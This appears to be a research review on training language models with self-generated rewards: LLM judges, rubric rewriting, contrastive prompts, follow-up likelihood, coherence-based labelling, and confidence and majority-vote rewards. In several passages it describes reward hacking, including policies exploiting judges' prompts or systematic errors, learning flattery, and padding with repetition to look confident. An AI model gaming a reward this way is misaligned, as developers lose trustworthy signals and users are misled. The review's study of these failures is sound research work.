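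The results still depended on the judge's prompt. The researchers tested two prompts, both of which gave the judge only the expression, the available numbers and the target. One, adapted from Simonds and colleagues' work, listed four checks. The other also told the judge not to look for its own solution and to reject immediately any expression containing words. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved only with this stricter prompt. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

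The researchers class this reward as external, like program execution and proof checkers, because it relies on a task with easily checked answers. They argue that external checks stay equally reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but here the model itself gave the verdicts, and their reliability depended on the prompt and on earlier training. The experiment is therefore better seen as a case where self-judgement worked.

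### Why Countdown worked and essays did not

Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, a judge can confirm in two steps that 3 × 5 + 7 is correct. A policy might have to search through 192 ways of combining the numbers to find that answer. With four numbers there are 7,680 ways, although many of the combinations in both cases are equivalent.

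A judge doesn't have to be better than the policy at solving a problem if the answer is easy to check. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a policy's answers to integration problems. On a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, GPT-4o scored 42%, while the policy scored 50% before training on GPT-4o's verdicts and averaged 67% afterward. The exam has only 20 problems, so these figures are imprecise, but the policy clearly ended above its judge's level.

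Judging whether an essay is original or vivid has no comparable shortcut. One of the essay rubric's four criteria, grammar and punctuation, is fairly easy to check, and with GPT-3.5 it was the only one on which both the judge's scores and the human scores kept rising.

The three failed Countdown prompts show that easy checking isn't enough. The policy must also be unable to sway the judge through the text of its answer. Simonds and colleagues found that on simple integrals, Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, so correct answers earned an average reward of about 0.9 and incorrect ones about 0.1. The policy kept improving with this reward.

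But suppose the policy starts producing a type of wrong answer that the judge always accepts. That answer earns 1, so training favours it over a correct answer that earns 0.9. If such answers are rare at first, the problem won't be visible in the judge's average error rate. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore argues that developers should test a judge on the responses the policy produces during training, not only on a fixed set.

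Developers can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the final answer and by judging each response in a fresh context. Using fresh contexts kept GPT-3.5's essay scores close to the human ones. A stronger judge may also help, since GPT-4o was much less sensitive to prompt wording than the Qwen models. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models' ability to exploit judges will improve faster than their ability to detect exploitation.

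### Rewriting the judge's prompt during training

If a policy can learn to exploit a fixed prompt, developers can try changing the prompt during training. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which uses a second language model to revise the judge's rubric. Every few training steps, this model reads a sample of recent responses, the scores they received and the current rubric. It looks for scoring mistakes and loopholes, suggests new or more detailed criteria for each response, and merges the suggestions into one rubric.

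The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write argumentative essays, using judges and rubric writers with 32 or 72 billion parameters. The rubric writer revised the rubric 40 times during one pass through about 26,000 training examples. GPT-4o then made 10,000 head-to-head comparisons of essays from the trained policies. With judges of the same size, MPO beat training with a fixed prompt, even when a domain expert had written the prompt. Using the 72-billion-parameter model as both judge and rubric writer gave the best results.

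This is promising evidence that MPO can save people the work of designing prompts, but weaker evidence that it prevents reward hacking. GPT-4o was the only evaluator in the essay contest, and it may share preferences with the judge and the rubric writer. Comparing the final essays also doesn't show whether the policy exploited the changing rubric during training.

MPO's revisions added criteria to the rubric and widened the scoring ranges, and because training used the raw scores, this also changed the size of the reward. If a rubric grows from 10 points to 50 while the KL penalty weight β stays the same, the effect can be similar to dividing β by five. Some of MPO's advantage may therefore come from stronger optimisation rather than better judging. A fairer test would rescale the rewards or compare policies at the same KL divergence.

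The experiment is also weak evidence on whether a model can improve through its own verdicts, because the judges were at least 20 times larger than the policy. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* avoids a large judge by training a model to write criteria for each question, which a frozen judge with as few as 0.6 billion parameters then applies. The rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of the policy's responses correctly, and 0 otherwise. No person labels the pairs, so the method needs another rule to decide which response should win. If that rule picks the wrong response, the rubric writer learns to make the judge pick it too.

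## Preference labels obtained without asking for a verdict

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and that probability depends on the text before it. Contrastive prompts and follow-up likelihood use changes in this probability to label which response is better, without asking the model to judge. Internal Coherence Maximization still has the model assess each response, but it chooses the labels for a whole dataset together, so that they predict one another.

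### Opposite instructions

Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model answer each prompt twice under opposite instructions, for example once to be harmless and once to be harmful. RLCD labels the harmless-instruction response as preferred, trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy with PPO. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) points out that these labels are noisy, because the harmless instruction sometimes produces the worse response.

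Their own method, DLMA, uses the two instructions a second time to score each pair:

R(q, a₁, a₂) = log[π(a₁ | p₊, q) / π(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, q) / π(a₂ | p₋, q)].

Here π is the model's probability for a response, q is the prompt, and p₊ and p₋ are the good and bad instructions. Suppose a₁ has a log probability of −40 under the good instruction and −44 under the bad one, while a₂ has −50 and −48. The score is (−40 + 44) − (−50 + 48) = 6, so a₁ counts as better. If odd phrasing lowered both of a₂'s log probabilities by another 10, the score would still be 6, whereas a judge that favours familiar phrasing would rate a₂ lower.

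The check is useful because the good instruction can produce the worse answer. In one published example, the model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the good instruction, it suggested telling the person that you never loved them, and under the bad instruction, it suggested cutting onions. DLMA scored the pair at −6.0, correctly marking the onion suggestion as the better answer.

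DLMA then trains the policy with a modified DPO loss:

−log sigmoid(β h₁ − β h₂ − β₁ R),

where h₁ and h₂ are the log ratios between the policy and the reference model for the two responses, β is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.2. A cap keeps R between −40 and 40. In this formula a₁ is always the response from the good instruction, so the score changes how hard training pushes towards a₁ but never reverses the label. At the start of training, the push is proportional to sigmoid(β₁ R), which is 0.77 for a score of 6 and 0.23 for a score of −6, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The cruel answer about crying would still gain a little.

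On pairs that the models had generated themselves, the sign of the score R from Llama 2 7B matched human labels 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the same model's direct verdicts and 66.2% for those of the 70-billion-parameter version. But on the response pairs that came with the safety dataset, the 7B model's score was right 51.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that texts from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and that those differences also affect the probabilities.

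GPT-4 compared policies trained on the scored pairs with alternatives. On safety prompts, it preferred the 7B DLMA policy to the RLCD policy 43% of the time and the reverse 25% of the time. Adding the score to the loss accounted for part of this advantage, since DLMA won 30% of comparisons against a version without the score in its loss and lost 17%. Against RLHF with human labels, DLMA won 40% and lost 38%. With 2,000 test prompts, a gap that small could easily be chance. The human labels also applied to responses already in the dataset, while DLMA learned from the model's own responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

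People still write the instructions, and the wording can affect the score. Liu and colleagues report that a second, longer pair of harmlessness instructions had similar effects, but they give no figures. One of their bad instructions tells the model that it can generate any kind of content. In the published example with the highest score, 50.2, the response from the bad instruction opens with "By generating content". Repeating an instruction's words probably makes a response more likely under that instruction, whether or not the response is harmful, so part of the score may measure repeated wording.

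### The user's next reply

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, score a response by what a user would probably write next. They wrote ten satisfied and ten dissatisfied replies for each of three aspects of helpfulness: understanding, engagement and following instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the satisfied replies, and "That makes no sense!" is its counterpart. For each aspect, the score of response r to prompt x is

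s(r) = mean log p(satisfied reply | x, r) − mean log p(dissatisfied reply | x, r),

and the final reward is the average over the three aspects.

If the satisfied reply has a log probability of −6 after response a and the dissatisfied one has −10, a scores 4. If the figures after response b are −9 and −8, b scores −1, so a ranks higher. A model trained on polite conversations may assign a high probability to thanks after any response. This would raise both scores by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

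When computed from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's probabilities, the follow-up score picked the preferred response in 66.4% of pairs on average across eight benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, averaged 65.7%, and the probability of the response itself averaged 56.3%. The paper's claim that the method matches strong reward models is true of only some of them. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs, averaged 76.3% on seven of the benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for the follow-up score on the same seven.

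Dropping all 20 replies for any one aspect lowered accuracy by less than two points. Dropping every satisfied reply lowered it by about nine points, and dropping every dissatisfied reply lowered it by about twelve, so the method needs the contrast between them. These tests only removed replies, so they don't show how much the labels would change if someone else had written the replies. Zhang and colleagues left the search for better replies to future work.

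The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. With a different set of prompts, the same Llama model reached 41.4% using labels from ArmoRM and 32.6% using the follow-up score. Adjusting for length raised the ArmoRM result and lowered the follow-up result, which suggests that the follow-up score partly rewarded longer answers.

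Fine-tuning the scoring model on 100,000 pieces of written feedback raised its average accuracy to 71.0% and clearly improved both policies. That feedback came from evaluators' comments in an existing dataset, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote as user replies. This fine-tuning makes the method depend on annotation again, though not on preference labels. The untuned version also relies on earlier labels, since Zhang and colleagues list Llama-3-8B-Instruct among the models that had already gone through DPO.

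Predicted satisfaction can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with its thumbs ratings. When a response confirms a user's false belief, the user may well reply that it makes perfect sense. The better the scoring model predicts such reactions, the more reliably it will reward flattery.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) does not need a preference-tuned model, because it works with a pretrained model that has had no further training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start from a list of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and use ICM to label each one true or false. Each such claim resembles the yes-or-no question that developers put to a judge, but ICM gives the model the other claims with their current labels before the model assesses the next one.

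The method looks for the set of labels D with the highest value of

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can infer each label from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

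Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The labels false, true, false, true fit a single idea of harmlessness. If the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three, U is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. The labels false, true, true, false also contain no contradiction, but they fit no obvious idea. If the model assigned each of these a probability of 0.4, U would be about −183.

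Now suppose every label is "true". The pattern is easy to continue, so each label might have a probability of 0.99, and together the labels contribute only −2. The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, which subtracts another 4, so U is about −6, higher than for the sensible labels. The penalty for contradictions is too weak to prevent this, so the search has to repair contradictions directly.

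It runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to claims already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the new set if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).

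The temperature T starts at 10 and declines, so the search accepts worse sets more often early on. With Δ = −5, it keeps the new set 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at step 1,000. Accepting worse sets lets the search undo early mistakes. On questions about common misconceptions, starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately. ICM took two to four steps per claim on average.

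### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on different labels for the same examples and measured their accuracy on new ones.

| | Benchmark's labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
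| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

In three of the tasks, the benchmark's labels are the correct answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they are the choices of one annotator per pair, while the test used the majority choice of four annotators. ICM therefore beat single annotations but might not beat a panel of annotators.

The blog task tests whether ICM can exceed human ability. Given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, annotators identified the man's post 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels did so about 80% of the time, so its accuracy can't have come from annotators' answers.

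The labels also worked better than their accuracy would suggest. The model learned less from correct labels that had been randomly flipped to match ICM's error rate. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's existing concept of the task better. That helps on a benchmark but is a concern when the labels define a reward, because a policy can exploit systematic errors. ICM's objective favours such errors because it scores a label more highly when other labels predict it.

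### A reward model and an assistant

To test ICM on a larger model, Wen and colleagues used it with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses. The pairs were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers split them into groups, fine-tuned the model on the current labels of all but one group, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the group left out.

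A reward model trained on these labels averaged 79% accuracy on RewardBench, better than one trained on 512 high-quality human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. The gap with the 5,000-label model was largest on two difficult parts of the benchmark, where that model reached 66% and most of the reward models scored close to chance.

The researchers then trained one assistant with ICM's reward model and another with a reward model based on human labels. Over 250,000 training episodes, the two reached similar average scores. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. An earlier summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an ICM assistant built on the smaller Haiku 3.5 outperformed the human-supervised version.

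A third reward model, the one Anthropic used in production for Claude 4 Opus, scored the Sonnet assistants. The scores are good evidence that ICM's labels can support a full training run, but weaker evidence about quality, because both assistants may have learned habits that the production reward model also overrates. Wen and colleagues do not report human comparisons of the assistants, or whether quality eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

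### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and labelled that one the better poem. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

A developer could add the preference to the description, but then people have supplied it in words. People also supply the prompts, the responses to compare and the rules about contradictions. For preferences that nobody has put into words, such as the tastes of a particular group of users, labels still carry information that ICM cannot recover.

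Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give one explanation for the successes and the failure. ICM scores each label given all the others, whereas their measure of coherence adds up the log probability of each label given only the labels before it. If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, this sum is the log probability of the entire labelling. Maximising it picks the labelling to which the pretrained model gives the highest probability, so the supervision comes from pretraining.

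They also prove a guarantee for a method that combines coherence with N correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = −2χ + log₂ e

and χ is the coherence of the correct labelling in bits. If χ is −100 and δ is 0.05, then 10,000 correct labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, while 400 guarantee nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ICM, which uses no correct labels, and for that case Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture. The formula does express the lesson of the sun poems, since a correct labelling that the model finds improbable has a very negative χ and makes the guarantee worthless.

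### When the model notices something else

A model may also represent the right concept less prominently than another one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several label-free methods, but not with ICM. The closest method was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples, then labels again with its own earlier labels as examples in the prompt. In an earlier comparison, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues), bootstrapped prompting produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

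In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems. Accuracy fell most when the prompt included the feature closest to sycophancy, a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods then lost more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2.

Another test used political statements that could be labelled by accuracy or by political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, bootstrapped prompting and nearly all the other methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of news comments where toxicity was more prominent than sexual explicitness, only bootstrapped prompting clearly followed a prompt that asked about sexual explicitness. The prompt's wording can therefore influence the labels, but it doesn't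 always override the feature that is most salient to the model.

The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths solutions. This matters for preference data because many pairs have no clearly better response, and a search that must label every pair will still mark one response as better.

Other attempts to repeat ICM were informal. In comments on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one person reported that ICM failed on a news dataset and suspected that the prompt's unusual format was the cause. Another found that the consistency rules mattered much more than mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the most important part. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the importance of the rules varied by task. Without the rules, the search almost always gave every preference claim the same label, but it rarely gave a single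 label to all the questions about misconceptions.

These failures would be hard to notice in practice. Canavan and colleagues could detect them because they had the correct answers, but developers would most want such methods where no correct answers exist.

### Training on the labels

Replacing the annotators doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were exploitable even with error-free labels, and any errors in the 5,000 ICM labels used to train a reward model would add to the problem. DLMA and follow-up likelihood use DPO instead of a separate reward model, but over-optimisation occurs with DPO too.

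Qiu and colleagues found that when they pushed their search for labels too hard towards high coherence, it settled on a narrow set of answers before exploring enough. They limited the pressure and stopped early, much as developers do when they train against a learned reward.

Labelling the policy's newest responses after each round of training is a more practical remedy when developers don't have to go back to annotators. Liu and colleagues ran DLMA for three rounds on safety prompts. The second policy beat the first 33% of the time and lost 23%, and the third beat the second 21% of the time and lost 18%. Fresh labels can correct a policy's new exploits only if the labelling method penalises them. If a pair of instructions overrates a certain phrase in the first round, it will probably do so again in the third, when the policy uses that phrase more often.

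## Rewarding confidence and agreement

Contrastive prompts, follow-up replies and ICM use a model's probabilities to label responses for training. Researchers can also skip the labels and use the model's confidence, or the agreement among its answers, directly as the reward. A confidence reward is high when the model generated each token with little uncertainty, and an agreement reward is high when many rollouts for the same prompt reach the same answer.

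Neither reward requires a verdict from the model, so the score can't depend on how a judge's prompt is worded. Both rely on the assumption that confident or consistent answers are more often correct. But training makes the policy more confident and consistent, so the assumption may hold at the start of a run and fail later.

### Measuring confidence

The common confidence rewards are computed from p_t, the model's probability distribution over every token it could write at position t. In the formulas below, y_t is the token the model wrote, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

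| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | mean of KL(U ‖ p_t) over all positions |
| Token entropy | −(mean of H(p_t) over all positions) |
| Average log probability | mean of log p_t(y_t) over all positions |
| Sequence probability | product of p_t(y_t) over all positions |

For a vocabulary of V tokens, the divergence in the first row is

KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens. If each has probability 0.25, self-certainty is 0. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.43, and with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 2.08. With 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 it is still 1.27, because the model has ruled out two tokens even though it cannot decide between the other two.

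Sequence probability penalises length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give 0.13, even though each token was more probable. The other three rewards avoid this by averaging.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement rewards require a way to tell when two responses give the same answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) extracts the final answer from each rollout. A rollout receives a reward of 1 if its answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this majority voting, even when the most common answer has less than half the votes.

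*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* lists several variants. EMPO, short for Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization, groups rollouts that mean the same thing and rewards each one by the size of its group:

r(y) = (number of rollouts in the same group as y) / (number of rollouts).

Suppose that four of eight rollouts answer A, three answer B and one answers C. TTRL gives these answers rewards of 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1, −1 and −1. EMPO gives them rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which become advantages of 0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. EMPO therefore mainly discourages C, the rare answer, and penalizes B, the close second, much less.

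Sampled translations and summaries rarely match exactly, so *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) scores each text by its average similarity to the other samples. This needs no reference texts or preference labels, but someone has to choose the function that measures similarity.

### Agreement across wordings

Co-Reward, another variant, adds a second vote on a rephrased version of the question. A response earns one point if its answer wins the vote on the original question and another if the same answer wins the vote on the rephrased one.

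*CPC-GRPO* (Kim and Kang, 2026) extends the idea to responses without a final answer to compare. The method generates responses to several paraphrases of a prompt, then computes each response's probability under the other paraphrases. The reward favours responses that are probable across the wordings. Suppose one response has an average log probability of −0.3 under its own wording and −1.5 under the others, while a second has −0.5 and −0.6. The second should earn more because it is more probable under the other wordings. Kim and Kang found it important to leave out each response's score under its own wording.

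They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and reported strong gains on RobustAlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. On question answering and programming, the average results were competitive with or better than those of the untrained models and other answer-free methods.

These rewards penalise prompt sensitivity as a fault in the policy. An answer that appears under only one wording loses reward, so the policy learns to respond in the same way however the question is phrased. But a mistake that the model makes under every wording gains reward, and a vague response that fits every version of the question might too. The paraphrases must also keep the original meaning, or a response that answers the original question correctly could lose reward.

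### The early gains

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, chose an answer by a vote among them, and learned from 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 35.6% to 68.1% on the easier AMC problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

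Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained less, rising from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it had not simply memorised answers to particular questions.

Voting still assigns some rewards correctly when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose three of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly rewards the first three and gives the right answer no reward, but it correctly gives the other four no reward.

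Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO and compared the result with models trained on correct answers and on majority votes. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, while LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test programming. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates.

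| | Before training | Correct answers | Majority votes | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 3.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

Self-certainty nearly matched the other rewards in mathematics and did better on programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, the model wrote repetitive text, so much of this gain may come from learning to write a coherent answer.

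### Why voting sharpens the policy

The early gains and later failures may have the same cause. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, published in March 2026, argues that intrinsic rewards lead to sharpening, where training concentrates probability on the answers a model already favours.

For majority voting, this follows from the closed-form optimum of RLHF, with its factor of exp(r/β) for each response. A response with the majority answer has r = 1, so its factor is e^(1/β), while every other response has a factor of 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, a full update, meaning training until the policy reaches the optimum for the current reward, gives it probability

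p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the majority answer starts at 40%, its probability rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. All the other answers shrink in proportion, so if the correct answer started at 35%, it falls to 21%, 10% and 4%.

The researchers prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes some progress towards the optimum. Real updates go only part of the way there. To check the theory, the researchers trained the model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts each. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% at step 50.

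Most training runs use far fewer rollouts, so the most common answer can change by chance. With eight rollouts, an answer the model gives 35% of the time gets more votes than one it gives 40% of the time in about 36% of cases. When two answers are this close, chance in the first few votes may determine which one training amplifies.

The multiplications accumulate because the KL penalty in the derivation is relative to the current policy at each update, as in repeated rounds of self-judgement. With a fixed reference model, the odds can grow by a factor of e^(1/β) only once, so the majority answer in the example would settle at 64% and the correct rival at 21%. With β = 0.1, however, the majority answer can exceed 99.9% even with a fixed reference model.

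The researchers' main runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Under the formula, a penalty of this size would let the odds grow by a factor of e^200, which may explain the short delay, although β in a GRPO run is not directly comparable to β in the formula.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect. With average log probability as the reward, one full update from the current policy π gives a response of T tokens a new probability proportional to

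π(y)^(1 + 1/(βT)).

With β = 0.01 and T = 100, the exponent is 2, so a response that was twice as probable as another of the same length becomes four times as probable. For most rewards other than voting, the researchers only sketch a proof. The sketch does not cover self-certainty, which can be as high for an improbable response as for a probable one.

### Rise and fall

To see how long the gains last, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. With eight rollouts per problem, training on majority votes initially matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy on AIME and AMC fell.

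The researchers then tried five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and how many responses each update used. Performance eventually declined under nearly all settings. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for one pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

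Sharpening alone does not explain why accuracy can fall towards zero. If the policy merely settled on its original majority answer to each problem, its accuracy would approach that of the majority vote, which is often higher than the model's average. In one test, the researchers held a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and updated the policy 1,024 times on the results. The voting reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero.

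Training on many problems at once must therefore change the policy in ways that the single-problem theorem doesn't cover. The policy may learn to give responses that agree with one another whatever the question, since answering "1" to every problem would earn full reward.

Interactions between problems can also help. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could beat the original model's majority vote, which would be impossible if training had only sharpened the model's answers to each problem towards the majority answer for that problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time before training, while its average accuracy afterwards was 68.1%. The paper labels the benchmark AIME 2024, but its scores for the trained models match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.

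### How each reward fails

The five rewards failed in different ways on DAPO-17k. Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither policy collapsed within one pass through the data. Sequence probability led to very short answers, as expected from a reward that penalizes length.

Using token entropy and average log probability as rewards led to repetition. Once a model has started to repeat a passage, the next token is easy to predict, so repetition raises the average log probability. If a response has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −0.2, adding 400 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.05, which makes the response look more confident without making it more correct.

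Self-certainty was unusually stable when the researchers changed the number of rollouts, but it improved accuracy little. It may have avoided collapse only because it is a weak reward.

### One problem at a time

The researchers also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was right. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The result depended mostly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

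*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar split for voting. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on AMC problems, it learned to give the majority answer reliably on some problems where that answer was initially correct, but it got worse on others. The paper attributes the decline to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

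A wrong reward on one problem could still help on another. Six later runs each trained the model on a single problem for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Every run corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. However, these same two problems had also gone from wrong to right in the 25 earlier single-problem runs. The model was evidently close to solving them already, so the result does not show that training on errors usually helps.

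### Small datasets

Training on majority votes remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-17k, but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems on three random selections each. Training directly on 40 AMC problems was also stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME.

They suggest that a small dataset changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO may contribute to the stability, because a problem provides no training signal once all its rollouts agree. With 32 problems, the rollouts came to agree quickly.

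Training remained stable even when the votes were wrong. The researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the votes were correct, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC had improved. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to adapt a model to a small set of questions, but it also raises doubts about what the reward contributed.

### Collapse as a diagnostic

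The same study proposes using collapse to choose models for training on correct answers. It defines the collapse step as the first step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from an answer key, falls below 1%. A wrong answer that differs from the majority answer earns no reward, which matches the answer key, so reward accuracy can fall this low only when nearly all rollouts for each problem agree on a wrong answer.

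Models varied widely in how long they stayed stable. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80%. Larger models were not always more stable, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4B version.

Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training on all seven. But three of the models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The study describes the method as needing no correct answers. Training can run without them, but measuring the collapse step as defined requires them, because they are used to calculate reward accuracy.

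### The same pattern in code

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems: self-certainty, token entropy, average log probability and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. It left out majority voting because two correct programs can look completely different.

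They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5. Training on test results reached 15.4% at step 100. Token entropy did better early on, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but then declined. Self-certainty fell furthest, to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, all four confidence rewards had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, while responses in the run with test results still averaged about 5,300. Some runs with other settings failed in the opposite way, with responses growing to the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

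On mathematics, self-certainty had been one of the most stable rewards, so a reward's formula alone does not determine how it will fail.

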